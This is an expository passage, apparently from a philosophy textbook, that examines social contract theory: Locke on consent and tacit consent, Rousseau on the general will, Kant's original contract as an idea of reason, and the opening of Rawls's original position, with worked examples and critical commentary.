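Locke agrees with Hobbes that people need a government to settle their quarrels. But he thinks they have duties to one another before any government exists, that only their own agreement can put them under a government, and that they may remove it if it turns against them. He was arguing mainly against Filmer, who traced the power of kings to the authority of fathers. His conclusions also suited the English government formed after the revolution of 1688, which he defended and served.

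### A law before any government

In Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*, the state of nature has a law of nature, which people can discover by reason. It forbids them to harm one another in their "life, health, liberty, or possessions". Locke's main argument for this law is that people are God's workmanship and property, so nobody may destroy another person, or even himself.

Hobbes's laws of nature are rules for staying alive, and they leave each person a right to everything while others are dangerous. Locke's law of nature gives people duties to others from the start, at least when their own survival is not at stake, and it makes promises binding without a sovereign. Locke says that a Swiss and an Indian who strike a bargain in the woods of America have to keep it, although they share no government. Any theory based on consent needs some source of obligation that doesn't depend on government,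 because an agreement that creates a government cannot get its force from that government.

Locke argues that the law of nature would be useless if nobody enforced it, and that everybody may enforce it because nobody in the state of nature has more authority than anyone else. Anyone may punish a thief, though only as far as reparation and deterrence require. Locke expected readers to find this a "very strange doctrine", and he defends it by asking what right a king has to punish a foreigner. He says English laws have no authority over an Indian who never joined English society. If an English magistrate may still punish him for a crime, the magistrate must be using a right that everyone has.

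People can live peacefully in Locke's state of nature. He reserves the name "state of war" for cases where someone uses force without right, or plainly intends to. But everyone in the state of nature is a judge in his own case, which makes disputes hard to settle. Suppose Ben's cattle trample Ada's barley, and both agree that he owes her something. Ada puts the damage at six sacks and takes them from his barn. Ben puts it at two, so he thinks she has stolen four and that he may punish her. They lack a settled law for such damage, an impartial judge, and someone strong enough to enforce the ruling. In his chapter on political society, Locke says that people are in civil society when they have a common law and judges to appeal to, with authority to punish offenders. To form such a society, each member gives the community his own power to punish.

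Locke argues that an absolute monarch remains in the state of nature with his subjects, because they cannot appeal against him to anyone impartial. They are worse off than people with no government, who can at least judge and defend their own rights. Locke compares anyone who would accept such a ruler for safety's sake to a man who avoids polecats and foxes but feels safe being eaten by lions.

### From everyone's consent to majority rule

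In section 95 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that since people are naturally free and equal, nobody can come under political power without consenting to it. Any number of people may unite, because those who stay out remain as free as before. The founding agreement is therefore unanimous among those who join, and it needs no one else's consent.

After that, the majority decides. Locke argues in section 96 that a single body can move only one way, so it must go where "the greater force" carries it, and he takes that force to be the majority. In the next two sections he adds that a member bound only by decisions he liked would have taken on no new obligation, and that unanimity is almost impossible to get because some people will be ill or busy and the rest will have different opinions and interests. A society that needed everyone's agreement would, he thinks, break up as soon as it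 formed.

A calculation supports Locke's point. If each member is 99% likely to support a proposal, independently of the others, ten people would pass it unanimously about 90% of the time, a hundred people about 37% of the time, and a thousand people about once in 23,000 attempts.

The argument about force is much weaker. Greater force might determine which side would win a fight, but not which side ought to decide, and fifty-one unarmed people are not a greater force than forty-nine armed ones. The argument from unanimity shows only that a society needs some easier rule, and a two-thirds vote might do as well. In section 99, Locke allows members to expressly agree on a number larger than a majority. They can also set up whatever form of government they like, including a monarchy. So people who have agreed to unite and settled nothing further have accepted majority rule. That seems a sensible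 default, and it means that when a member is outvoted, her own earlier consent obliges her to go along.

### Did it ever happen?

In section 100, Locke takes up the objection that history records no case of free and equal people meeting to found a government. He answers that writing arrives long after government does, so we should not expect a record. We hear little about Xerxes' soldiers before they joined his army, he argues, but nobody concludes that they were never children. He then gives examples of such foundings, including Rome, Venice and a group of emigrants from Sparta. He also cites the Spanish writer José de Acosta's report that many peoples of the Americas had no kings and chose captains when they needed them.

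The point about records explains why accounts of such agreements are missing, but it is no evidence that they took place, and the founding of Rome is largely legend. Locke also narrows his claim as he goes on, speaking only of governments that began peacefully and admitting that the earliest ones on record were mostly the rule of one man. This ruler was often a father whose grown children kept obeying him out of habit and trust. Locke counts their obedience as consent, but it is a much looser agreement than the one he describes in section 95.

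The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* points out that Locke did not treat the state of nature as only a thought experiment, and it seems to have mattered to him that at least some governments really began by agreement. Yet his theory depends less on the founders than this suggests, because he holds that a father cannot promise away his son's liberty. Even a contract signed by all our ancestors would not bind us, so each person has to consent for himself when he comes of age. Locke thinks we overlook this consent because people give it one at a time rather than together, and so we suppose that they are subjects by birth.

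Some of Locke's opponents held that everyone is born a subject and therefore has no right to start a new government. Locke replied that, if so, there could be only one lawful government in the world, and he asked them to show which one it was.

### Members and visitors

Locke explains how an adult consents in sections 119 to 122. He thinks express consent raises no difficulty, but that it is hard to say what should count as tacit consent and how far it binds. His answer strongly favors governments. He holds that anyone who has "any possessions, or enjoyment" of any part of a country has tacitly consented to obey its laws.

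| | Express consent | Tacit consent |
|---|---|---|
| **How a person gives it** | By an explicit promise to join | By holding land, lodging for a week, travelling on the highway, or just being in the territory |
| **What it makes him** | A full member of the society | Someone who must obey the laws but is not a member |
| **How long it lasts** | For life, unless the government dissolves or a public act cuts him off | Until he gives up the land or leaves |

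Locke compares a person who consents only tacitly to a man who stays for a while with another family. He has to follow the rules of the house, but he does not become one of the family. In the same way, a foreigner could live in England all his life, protected by its laws and obliged in conscience to obey them, without becoming a member of its society.

Locke does not say when ordinary English people gave their express consent. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, argues that Locke meant consent in words, as Hobbes and the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf did, but grants that the occasions for it remain obscure. Oaths of allegiance are one possibility. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, suggests that express consent comes chiefly from seeking to vote. If Russell is right, an Englishman who has never sworn an oath has much the same standing as a resident foreigner,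 since he must obey the laws and may emigrate for good, while a neighbour who took an oath can never give up his membership. Oddly, this would mean that many natives are not members of their own society, and that the people who commit themselves most openly are the least free to change their minds.

Russell also finds Locke inconsistent about inheritance. In sections 116 and 117, a son who wants his father's land must become a member of his father's society, which requires express consent. In sections 120 and 121, he need only accept the government's authority while he holds the land, as a buyer would. Russell recommends dropping the stronger condition, because the weaker one already stops heirs from withdrawing their land from the government's authority.

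The highway example conflicts with Locke's defense of everyone's right to punish, which relies on the claim that a country's laws have no authority over a foreigner. A foreigner who commits a crime in England is in English territory, so by section 119 he has already consented to obey English law, and so the magistrate needs no natural right to punish him.

### How does the state get its land?

Even if using a road can be a way of consenting, Locke has to explain why the government may set terms for using it. In section 120 he argues that the first members put their land under the government's jurisdiction when they joined. He thinks it would be contradictory to join a society in order to regulate property and then exempt one's own land. The land stays under that jurisdiction as long as the commonwealth lasts, and anyone who inherits or buys it has to accept that condition.

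Mack (2022), in *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits*, objects that this makes consent irrelevant. In his example, Abe's dinner guest Bea takes off all her clothes, and Abe tells her to put them back on if she wants to stay. Bea has to comply because it is Abe's house, whether or not she accepts his right to make the rules. If a state has authority over its territory, residents have to obey for the same reason, and calling their presence consent adds nothing. That authority also came from an agreement among earlier landowners, so our ancestors' compact binds us after all. Locke could reply that a father may attach conditions to his land but may not bind his son. But if all the land in the country carries the same condition, the son can't escape it there by refusing his inheritance.

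The founding raises a further problem. Suppose nine farmers form a commonwealth, and a tenth, whose farm lies in the middle, refuses to join. By section 95 he keeps his natural liberty, so the new state has no authority over him, and by Locke's own standard the nine have no right to govern him anyway. Fritz (2025), in *Territorial Tensions*, presents the general problem as a dilemma. A state with a unified and fairly stable territory will include people who have not consented, which undermines its legitimacy, but a state with authority only over those who have consented cannot function properly as a state. She concludes that the Lockean account of territory is incoherent, and she would give up the state in favour of political arrangements without a monopoly of force. Her article *Locke(D) in a Dilemma* (2026) also addresses territorial authority.

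Defenders of Locke have tried to make the state's claim to land more modest. *The Mystery of Territory* argues that owners keep their land and transfer only their right to enforce property rights. This makes it easier to see why the nine farmers would agree, but the tenth has not transferred even that right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van der Vossen suggests that governments first ruled over people who tacitly accepted them, and that treaties between governments later fixed the borders. But a treaty cannot supply the consent of someone who accepted neither government.

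A better reply might be that the holes will tend to close, since land that joins a commonwealth stays in it and the tenth farmer's heirs may decide to join. This would make Fritz's dilemma less pressing over time, but it would not give the state authority over anyone who still refuses.

### Government as a trust

Hobbes's sovereign promises his subjects nothing, so he cannot break a promise to them. Locke instead treats government as a trust. Someone who manages an orphan's money may have wide powers over it, but he holds them for the orphan's benefit and should lose them if he spends the money on himself. Locke grants that early peoples often gave power to one man without express limits, but he says they entrusted it to him only for the public good and safety.

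According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Locke, the community always remains the supreme power. It can take power back if its rulers ignore the law, stop its representatives from meeting, change how elections work without the community's consent, or hand it over to a foreign power. People may also rebel against a government that tries to take away their rights. Locke allows the executive a *prerogative* to act without legal authority, or even against the law, for the public good, so breaking the law is not always a breach of trust. For example, a king may have a house pulled down to stop a fire from spreading through a city.

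When the people and their government disagree about whether it has broken the trust, nobody on earth has the authority to judge between them. The people can then only "appeal to heaven", which means taking up arms and letting God decide who is right. Hobbes feared this because it makes subjects the judges of their sovereign. Locke answers that oppressed people will probably rebel anyway, that people who are not oppressed are unlikely to, and that the threat of rebellion makes tyranny less likely. His second claim looks optimistic, because ambition and false rumours can also start rebellions. But Hobbes leaves most subjects with no remedy against a cruel ruler until he attacks them personally. Locke's position therefore seems stronger, unless needless rebellions are much more common or more destructive than tyranny.

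### What does consent add?

Locke's theory has a clear advantage where people really have agreed to a government, because their duty to obey comes from something they chose to do, like Ruth's duty to drive her neighbour to the airport. His limits on rulers are just as attractive, but they do not obviously come from consent. The law of nature largely fixes the terms of government before anyone agrees to them. Nobody has a right to kill or rob the innocent, or arbitrary power over his own life, so nobody can give a ruler such powers.

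Hanna Pitkin (1966), in *Obligation and Consent*, argues that if merely being in a country counts as consent, then everyone consents to every government, including the worst tyranny. Yet Locke denies that anyone has a duty to obey a tyrant, so the duty must depend on the quality of the government. On her reading, people must obey a government if they *ought* to consent to it, because it keeps to the authority that rational founders would have given it. Pitkin finds this doctrine of hypothetical consent in Locke and also defends it as her own view.

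Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, replies that consent can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose a man promises to help a friend commit a murder and also promises to give him half his income for the year. Only the second promise binds him, but it binds him because he made it, not because giving away money is morally acceptable. In the same way, consent could be the only source of the duty to obey even if it binds people only to decent governments.

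This clears Locke of contradiction, and it fits his repeated statements that only a man's own consent can make him a subject. It does not fully answer Pitkin. We can tell who owes money under a promise because some people promised and others did not. If everyone inside the borders has consented, whatever they think or intend, consent cannot distinguish people who have a duty to obey from those who do not. Simmons defends consent as Locke's official view, but he thinks that Locke's examples of tacit consent are not really consent.

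Locke needs actual consent to justify taxation. Mack argues that laws against theft and assault can bind people who never agreed to them, because these laws only specify and enforce duties everyone already had. Charging people for the police, however, does require their agreement. If Cici stops Dee from robbing Bea and then sends Bea a bill, Bea does not have to pay it, because she never agreed to. Mack concludes that a Lockean government needs the express and voluntary agreement of each taxpayer. Locke himself accepts the consent of the majority. But the majority can consent for a taxpayer only if she has agreed to join the society, so Locke has to show that ordinary people, and not just the founders, made that agreement and were free to refuse it.

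## Rousseau and Kant: laws a people could give itself

Jean-Jacques Rousseau gives a reason to think that consent would not be enough to make a state legitimate, even if Locke could show that every taxpayer in England had agreed to join the society. In Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), everyone agrees to a social contract that turns out to be a swindle. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he asks what sort of contract could make a state legitimate.

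### A pact that suited the rich

Rousseau's story in the *Discourse* depends on what happens after people learn to farm and work metal. Those who are stronger or more skilful get more out of the same day's work, and over the generations their families take up all the land. The others have lost nothing, but they are now poor because everything around them has an owner. They have to live off the rich or rob them. This leads to a war much like the one Hobbes describes, except that it comes from property and inequality rather than from the natural condition of mankind.

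Everyone risks his life in this war, but only the rich risk their property too, and they know that their claims to it are weak. If a rich man says that he built his wall himself, a hungry neighbour can ask who gave him the ground, and why anyone should pay him for work that nobody asked him to do. So the rich man proposes that he and his neighbours unite to protect the weak from oppression, under rules that bind the powerful and the weak alike. They accept, and "all ran headlong to their chains, in hopes of securing their liberty". The new laws turn what the rich had seized into permanent property, and the poor have to work for the rich.

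Rousseau presents this as a conjecture, and says his argument would survive if states had begun differently. In the story, nobody forces the poor to accept, and the rules apply to everyone. But rules that protect what each person already has are worth far more to someone with a thousand acres than to someone with none, who gains very little from them. The poor also accept because they fear the war and cannot foresee how the rules will work, while the people who can foresee it expect to benefit. Carole Pateman and Charles Mills later adapted the idea of a fraudulent contract to sex and race.

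So even a unanimous agreement may fail to justify a state if its terms are unjust or if some of the parties were in no position to judge them. A follower of Locke could reply that fraud cancels consent. That reply addresses the misleading speech but not the parties' starting positions, since hungry people who owned nothing might also have agreed after an honest speech.

### Why nobody can agree to be a slave

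Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, says he does not know how people who are born free came to be everywhere in chains, but he thinks he can say what would make the chains legitimate. He argues that force cannot, because it creates no duty to obey. A traveller robbed at gunpoint had better hand over his purse, but he has no duty to give it up if he can keep it. Legitimate authority must therefore come from agreement. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had argued that if one man can make himself a slave, a whole people can make itself subject to a king. Rousseau argues in Book I, chapter 4, that neither a man nor a people can give up their freedom in this way.

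Rousseau says that a man who sells himself at least gets his keep in return, whereas a king gets his own keep from his subjects. The king may give them peace, but Rousseau replies that there is peace in dungeons too. Parents also could not bind their children to such a bargain, so each generation would have to accept the king afresh, and his power would then no longer be arbitrary.

Rousseau's main objection is that a contract of slavery puts no obligation on the master. Suppose Piers signs himself over to Hugh completely in return for £1,000. Everything Piers has, including any right to the £1,000, now belongs to Hugh, so Piers cannot complain if Hugh never pays. Kant argues similarly in *Theory and Practice* (1793) that someone who contracted to have only duties and no rights would give up his right to make contracts, and so would invalidate the contract he had just made.

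This argument would not apply to a contract that left Piers one enforceable right, such as having Sundays off. Rousseau also objects more broadly that to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man. If Piers has no will of his own, nothing he does can be right or wrong.

Rousseau also rejects Hobbes's view that defeated people owe obedience in return for their lives. Soldiers who lay down their arms have stopped being enemies, so the victor has no right to kill them and gives them nothing by sparing them. They have to obey him only as long as he can force them to.

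### Obeying only oneself

Rousseau points out that a people must be a people before it can give itself to a king, because it has to deliberate about the decision. If a hundred people want a master and ten do not, the hundred can decide for the ten only if all of them had already agreed to accept majority votes. Like Locke, he therefore needs a unanimous agreement at the start. In his chapter on voting, he says that people who refuse to join are merely left out, as "foreigners among citizens", though he counts residence as consent once the state exists.

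In chapter 6, Rousseau sets out the problem that the agreement has to solve. People need to combine their strength to protect each person and his goods, but in a way that each "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". Hobbes's subjects do not meet this condition, because they obey somebody else.

Rousseau's solution is for each member to give himself and all his rights to the whole community. He thinks this is safe because everyone does the same. Nobody has an interest in making the terms harsh, since they would be harsh for him too, and each member gains the same right over the others that he gives them over himself. Members cannot hold any rights back because nobody could settle disputes about them, which is much the same reason Hobbes gave against limiting the sovereign. But unlike Hobbes's subjects, who submit to a ruler, Rousseau's submit to an assembly of themselves.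 They make the laws as citizens and obey them as subjects. Rousseau calls this assembly the *sovereign*, and the officials who apply its laws are only the government.

A member may still prefer that others obey the law while he breaks it. Suppose a town forbids anyone to dam the stream, and a miller would profit from a dam as long as nobody upstream built one. Rousseau says the whole body of citizens must compel such a person to obey, which means he will be "forced to be free".

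His explanation is less alarming than the phrase, because he says that this condition protects each citizen against "all personal dependence". If the miller can dam the stream, the people below him need his goodwill to get water, and he needs the goodwill of whoever lives above him. The law takes away his power over his neighbours and protects him from theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* calls this "republican freedom", meaning that the law protects a person from being subject, like a serf, to someone else's will.

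In chapter 8, Rousseau distinguishes three kinds of liberty. *Natural liberty* is a right to whatever one can get, limited only by one's strength. Under the contract, people exchange it for *civil liberty*, which is limited by the general will but comes with secure property. They also gain *moral liberty*, which is obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself. The miller clearly gains civil liberty from a ban on dams, but it is much harder to see how he is obeying himself when the constables break up his dam. He would be obeying himself only if the law were somehow his own will.

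### The general will and the will of all

Rousseau contrasts the general will, which aims at the common good, with the will of all, which is the sum of what citizens want for themselves.

Suppose the wells have gone bad in a town of 99 households, and the town has to choose between two laws. Under the first, the town would pipe water to every house and charge each household £50 a year. Under the second, it would pipe water only to houses near the river, where digging is cheap, but charge every household £30 a year.

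| | 66 households by the river | 33 households on the hill |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipes to every house** | Water for £50 | Water for £50 |
| **Pipes near the river only** | Water for £30 | No water, but still pay £30 |

If each household votes for what suits it best, the cheaper law wins by 66 votes to 33, which Rousseau calls the will of all. If they ask instead what would be good for a town in which everyone needs water, they should all vote for pipes to every house, since the river households could hardly defend making the hill households pay for pipes that do not reach them. Rousseau says that a will is general less because of the number of voters than because of the common interest that unites them.

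Rousseau also says, puzzlingly, that the general will is what remains when we take away from people's private wills "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another". The river households would like the hill households to pay for their pipes, and the hill households would like the reverse. Rousseau may mean that these wishes cancel out and leave one that everybody shares, for clean water at a fair price. But they will not cancel out in a vote if one side has twice as many votes, which is why Rousseau fears factions. He would like citizens to belong to none, or failing that, to many roughly equal ones.

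### Was the outvoted citizen mistaken?

Suppose the town has decided to pipe water to every house and now has to choose between a flat charge and meters. This time everyone thinks about the good of the town. Nora votes for the flat charge and loses by 60 to 39. How can she be obeying only herself when she pays by the meter?

Rousseau answers in Book IV, chapter 2 that the assembly asked Nora whether the proposal was in line with the general will, not whether she liked it. The general will is her will too, because as a citizen she wants what is good for the town. The vote shows that she was mistaken about what the general will required, so if her side had won, she would have got something she did not really want. She is like a woman waiting on the wrong platform for the train to Leeds. A friend who steers her to the right platform helps her do what she wants, even if she protests.

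This works only if the vote is good evidence of the general will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, modern accounts that treat democracy as a way of finding the truth often start from a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose one of the charges really is better for the town, and each of the 99 households, judging independently, has a 60% chance of identifying it. The majority then has about a 98% chance of being right. Nora can also use the margin to work out how likely she is to be wrong. If the two charges seemed equally likely to be better before anyone voted, each vote for meters multiplies the odds in their favour by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. Meters won by 21 votes, so the odds that Nora was wrong are 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1.

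These figures are very sensitive to the conditions:

| What changes | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing (99 independent votes, each 60% likely to be right) | 98% |
| The households vote in three equal blocs, each 60% likely to be right | 65% |
| The meters win by only one vote | 60% |
| Bad information leaves each household only 40% likely to be right | 2% |

Rousseau wrote before Condorcet proved his theorem, but he asks for similar conditions: voters need adequate information and should form their own opinions. He also thinks that the more serious the question, the closer the vote should be to unanimous. He admits that his answer to the outvoted citizen assumes the majority still has all the qualities of the general will, and says that when it doesn't, nobody is free, whichever side he takes.

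Even under good conditions, evidence that a law is good does not show that Nora wills it. A surgeon may be almost certain that a patient would be better off with an operation, but a patient who refuses has not consented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many commentators find Rousseau's argument unconvincing.

Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, offers a better version of it, in which the general will is a shared ability to decide together in the light of a shared idea of the common good. This combines two other views. Some interpreters take the general will to be whatever a properly run vote produces, but Rousseau says that it always aims at the common good, and no voting procedure can guarantee that. Others define it by the common good, but have trouble explaining why he insists that citizens vote in person and says that the English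 are free only while they are electing Parliament. If one partner in a couple replaces the television without asking, the couple has not made the decision, even if both like the new one. In the same way, citizens would not be obeying themselves if a wise ruler imposed the right law on them. On this account, Nora's vote is only an opinion. She wills that the town decide together, and the result settles what she wills about the charge.

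This explains why voting matters so much to Rousseau, and it fits some experiences. A violinist who argued for a slower tempo may play the faster one wholeheartedly once the quartet has chosen it. But few people feel this way about their state. Rousseau himself thinks that a people needs an extraordinary *legislator* to found it, someone who can change human nature so that each individual becomes part of a larger whole. If Nora has never come to see herself as part of such a whole, it seems false that she obeys only herself. She may well have a duty to pay, since she agreed to accept majority decisions. But that is Locke's answer, which accepts that she lost and gives her a reason to put up with it.

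### Does the general will license oppression?

Benjamin Constant, a French liberal who had lived through the Revolution, thought Rousseau's theory was dangerously useful to despots. *On the Sovereignty of the People* (1815) points out that the whole people cannot exercise its power itself, so a citizen who gives himself to all in fact gives himself to the few who act in their name. Those few do not share the burdens they impose, so the equality that was supposed to make total surrender safe disappears. Rousseau's claim that an outvoted citizen was mistaken about the general will makes this worse, because rulers who claim to know what a dissenter really wills can call his imprisonment freedom.

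The charge that Rousseau's political thought is authoritarian has lasted. Berlin (1952), in *Freedom and Its Betrayal*, a series of BBC lectures, drew attention to the authoritarian implications of *The Social Contract*. Kateb (1961), in *Aspects of Rousseau's Political Thought*, called the totalitarian reading a slander and blamed it mainly on the historian J. L. Talmon.

Rousseau's best defence is in Book II, chapter 4, where he says that the general will must "both come from all and apply to all". All the citizens vote on a law, and it binds them all on the same terms, so each thinks of himself when he votes for everybody. A law may not name anyone, and the sovereign has no right to burden one subject more than another. A committee that orders a man's arrest without a law is therefore not carrying out the general will, and even a whole town voting to exile a particular family is not making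 a law. Revolutionaries who persecuted their enemies in the name of the general will were misusing the theory.

How much a general law protects citizens depends on how alike they are. A ban on Sunday trading names nobody and applies to everyone, but a Jewish shopkeeper who already closes on Saturdays loses a second day's business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that where people differ greatly in wealth, occupation or culture, a voter cannot judge a law fairly just by imagining how it would affect him. The rich man in the *Discourse* also offered rules that applied to everyone. In a note at the end of Book I, Rousseau says that equality under bad governments is an illusion that keeps the pauper poor, and that society benefits people only "when all have something and none too much". So his legitimate contract requires fairly equal citizens as well as general laws.

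This defence does not answer one of Constant's points, that part of every person's life, including religion and opinion, lies outside society's authority, however large the majority. Rousseau's rule stops a majority from singling people out, but not from imposing on everyone a restriction that only a few will mind. He says the sovereign cannot impose burdens that are useless to the community, but he also makes the sovereign the only judge of what the community needs to control, so the few have nobody to appeal to. His theory therefore does little to prevent the oppression Constant feared, though it does not license it.

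### Kant: could a whole people agree?

Kant keeps Rousseau's idea that laws should come from the united will of the people, but he does not require the people to meet and vote on them. In the second part of "Theory and Practice", which he directed against Hobbes, he says that the original contract cannot have been an actual event. Otherwise, people could not regard themselves as bound by a constitution until someone had proved from history that the agreement took place. Kant calls the contract "merely an idea of reason", but one that obliges legislators to make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to.

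Kant does not need an actual agreement because he thinks people are not entitled to stay out of the state. People who live side by side cannot help affecting one another, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, he holds that they have a duty to enter a civil condition to realise and preserve their freedom. In his view, the purpose of law is to make each person's freedom compatible with everyone else's, not to make people happy, since they disagree about what happiness is. He considers even a kind government the greatest despotism imaginable if it treats its subjects as children and decides what is good for them.

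Kant asks whether a whole people *could* agree to a law, not whether they did agree or would agree if asked. His examples show the difference if we add a little imagined history to the first.

| Law | Did they agree? | Would they if asked? | Could they? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hereditary ruling class, which the villagers swore to accept and still revere | Yes | Yes | No, so it is unjust |
| A war tax on everyone in proportion, for a war that most people think unnecessary | No | No | Yes, so it is just |
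| The same war tax, but with some landowners exempt and others of the same class not | No | No | No, so it is unjust |

Kant argues that being born is not something a person does, so it cannot give him a lower legal standing than anyone else. Every subject must be free to reach whatever rank his talent, industry and luck can earn him. A lord may leave his son a fortune but not a right to rule. The villagers' oath does not change their legal standing, because Kant thinks nobody can lose his legal equality by contract.

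Subjects may be quite sure that a war is unnecessary, but they still have to treat a tax to fund it as just. The war might be unavoidable and the tax indispensable, so a whole people could agree to pay. They could not all agree to a tax that spared some landowners and not others, because it would distribute the burden unequally, and they may protest against it.

Kant has good reason not to rely on what people would say, since their answers might depend on habit, fear, or the hope that someone else will pay. The poor in Rousseau's *Discourse* accepted the rich man's proposal, and most people would probably reject most taxes.

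Kant says that a law is right as long as we can suppose, without contradiction, that an entire people agrees to it. Taken literally, this rules out almost nothing, since we can consistently imagine a nation of serfs who vote unanimously for their lords. He must mean something like "could agree without giving up their standing as free and equal persons". But then whether a law is right depends mostly on freedom and equality, and the imagined agreement is mainly a way of checking the law against them. That check can still be useful, because a minister who wants to exempt his friends from a tax has to ask how the people who pay it could accept the exemption.

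### How much does the test protect people?

Kant lets subjects use his test to criticise a law but not to resist it, even when the ruler has broken the original contract and become a tyrant. He argues, much as Hobbes did, that anyone who could judge between the people and the ruler would be another head of state above the head of state. Locke allowed the people to resist by force, but Kant thinks that a general practice of resistance would destroy the only condition in which people can have rights. The people's only safeguard is "freedom of the pen", which Kant expects a well-meaning ruler to allow because he will want to hear about his mistakes. It offers little protection against a ruler who does not mean well and can shut down the newspapers.

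Kant's use of the test is also uneven. He thinks it forbids a law that fixes religious doctrine permanently, because a people may not stop its descendants from correcting its mistakes. Yet he denies the vote to servants, shop assistants and labourers because, he says, they let other people make use of them and so are not their own masters. A wig-maker, who sells a product, may vote, but a barber, who sells only his labour, may not. Kant admits that this line is hard to draw, and it is unclear how a barber could have agreed to it.

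Kant could answer that the barber is free to work his way up. But he also says that equality before the law is consistent with "the utmost inequality" of possessions, which families may pass on for generations. He would forbid a law that kept great estates undivided for ever, but unlike Rousseau, he does not require that nobody have too much. The rich man in the *Discourse* promised his neighbours the same rules for everyone and security for what each already had. A whole people could seemingly agree to those terms in Kant's sense, so the pact that Rousseau thought was a swindle might well pass Kant's test.

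## Rawls: principles chosen under fair conditions

The rich man in Rousseau's *Discourse* knew how much land he owned when he proposed his contract, so he could pick terms that protected it. Rawls asks what people would agree to if none of them knew whether they were rich or poor. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) says he wants to carry the contract theory of Locke, Rousseau and Kant to a higher level of abstraction. He calls the result *justice as fairness* because people choose the principles of justice in a fair situation.

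### An agreement on principles

Hobbes's contract creates a sovereign, and Locke's creates a political society. Rawls's parties already belong to a society, and they choose principles for its basic structure, which includes the constitution, markets, property rules and the family. Rawls starts there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth. In a country without free schools, a farm labourer's daughter and a landowner's daughter will be on very unequal terms long before either makes a bargain with anyone.

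Rawls does not use a state of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that, in his view, people learn to reason, speak and cooperate only by growing up in some society. So he thinks it makes no sense to ask how much of a person's income exceeds what that person would have had outside society. Gauthier's bargainers must answer that sort of question, because each starts from what he could produce without the others.

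Rawls acknowledges that nobody ever made the agreement. People do not literally join a society voluntarily, since they are born into one. But he thinks a society would come as close as it can to being a voluntary scheme if its institutions satisfied principles that free and equal people would accept under fair conditions. Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anyone. Rawls says that imagining the choice helps us see what follows from its conditions, which we already accept or could come to accept on reflection. He does not claim that the agreement binds us as a promise would.

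### The original position, piece by piece

Rawls illustrates the need for special conditions with an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet, Luke plays the piano, and they must divide the evenings between them. Matthew would rather both play at once than neither, whereas Luke would rather have silence. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's theory of bargaining gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls replies that the same theory would let Matthew play whenever he liked if he were a drummer who did not care whether Luke was playing, and that the ability to make threats should not determine what is fair.

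The *veil of ignorance* prevents the parties from choosing principles to favour themselves. They do not know their class, talents, sex, race, religion or aims in life, or even whether they like taking risks. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew he was poor he would probably propose the opposite. The parties do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, because they need principles that would work among real people.

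The parties also do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they are all alive at the same time, so they could agree to save nothing for their successors. Rawls prevents this by requiring them to choose principles that they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

Since nothing distinguishes the parties, an argument that convinces one will convince them all. Rawls accepts that we can therefore study the agreement through the reasoning of one person picked at random. This makes it a strange sort of contract, because it involves no bargaining. He keeps the word "contract" partly because it suggests that the principles must be acceptable to everyone and publicly known.

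The parties are also *mutually disinterested*: they try to advance their own aims and take no interest in one another's. They need not be selfish, since a party's aims might turn out to be those of a missionary or a devoted father. They feel no envy, so they do not mind others having more. Rawls does not make them benevolent because he wants to assume as little as possible about human kindness. He also argues that disinterest and ignorance together have much the same effect as benevolence, because a person who might turn out to be anyone has to consider how everyone will fare.

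Because the people choosing principles do not know their own aims, Rawls has them compare principles in terms of *primary goods*, which are things a rational person is presumed to want whatever else he wants. The main ones are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. Some people, such as monks, may turn out not to want much money, but they do not have to keep it. In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls admits he had left unclear whether these goods depend only on human psychology. He now defines them as what people need as free and equal citizens, which makes the list partly a moral one.

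The parties choose from a short list of theories. It includes Rawls's own two principles, *utilitarianism* in two forms (maximise either total or average well-being), *perfectionism* (promote human excellence), and several mixtures. Rawls calls this method unsatisfactory, since a better theory might be missing from the list, but he can't see how to describe every possible theory. So even if every step of his argument works, it shows only that his principles are better than the others on the list.

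Rawls also restricts what can go on the list. Principles must be general, so "everyone is to serve Pericles' interests" is out because it names somebody. They must apply to everyone, and they must rank conflicting claims without leaving the result to force or cunning. The two remaining conditions matter most for his later argument:

- *Publicity* means that everyone will know the principles. A utilitarian cannot recommend teaching people some other morality on the grounds that they would be happier believing it.
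- *Finality* means that there is no higher standard to appeal to and no second chance to choose. The parties must not agree to anything that they might be unable to live with.

Finally, the parties assume that everyone will comply with the principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position*, Charles Mills objects that principles for a perfectly just society do not help us judge one with a long history of racial injustice. The entry replies that we need such principles to tell how unjust a society is, and a further theory of how to repair it. We do seem to need some standard, but people recognised slavery as unjust without first working out what a perfect society would be like, and Rawls's principles do not determine what a state owes to the descendants of slaves.

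### Does a fair procedure make its result fair?

Rawls distinguishes three ways a procedure can relate to a fair result. When people share a cake, they already know that equal slices are fair, and they can get them by making the person who cuts take the last piece. In a criminal trial, we know the court should convict only the guilty, but no procedure guarantees this. With a series of honest and voluntary bets, there is no separate standard for who should end up with the money, so any result is fair if the betting was fair. Rawls calls this last case *pure procedural justice*, and he wants the original position to work the same way. If the parties choose under fair conditions, whatever principles they choose are just.

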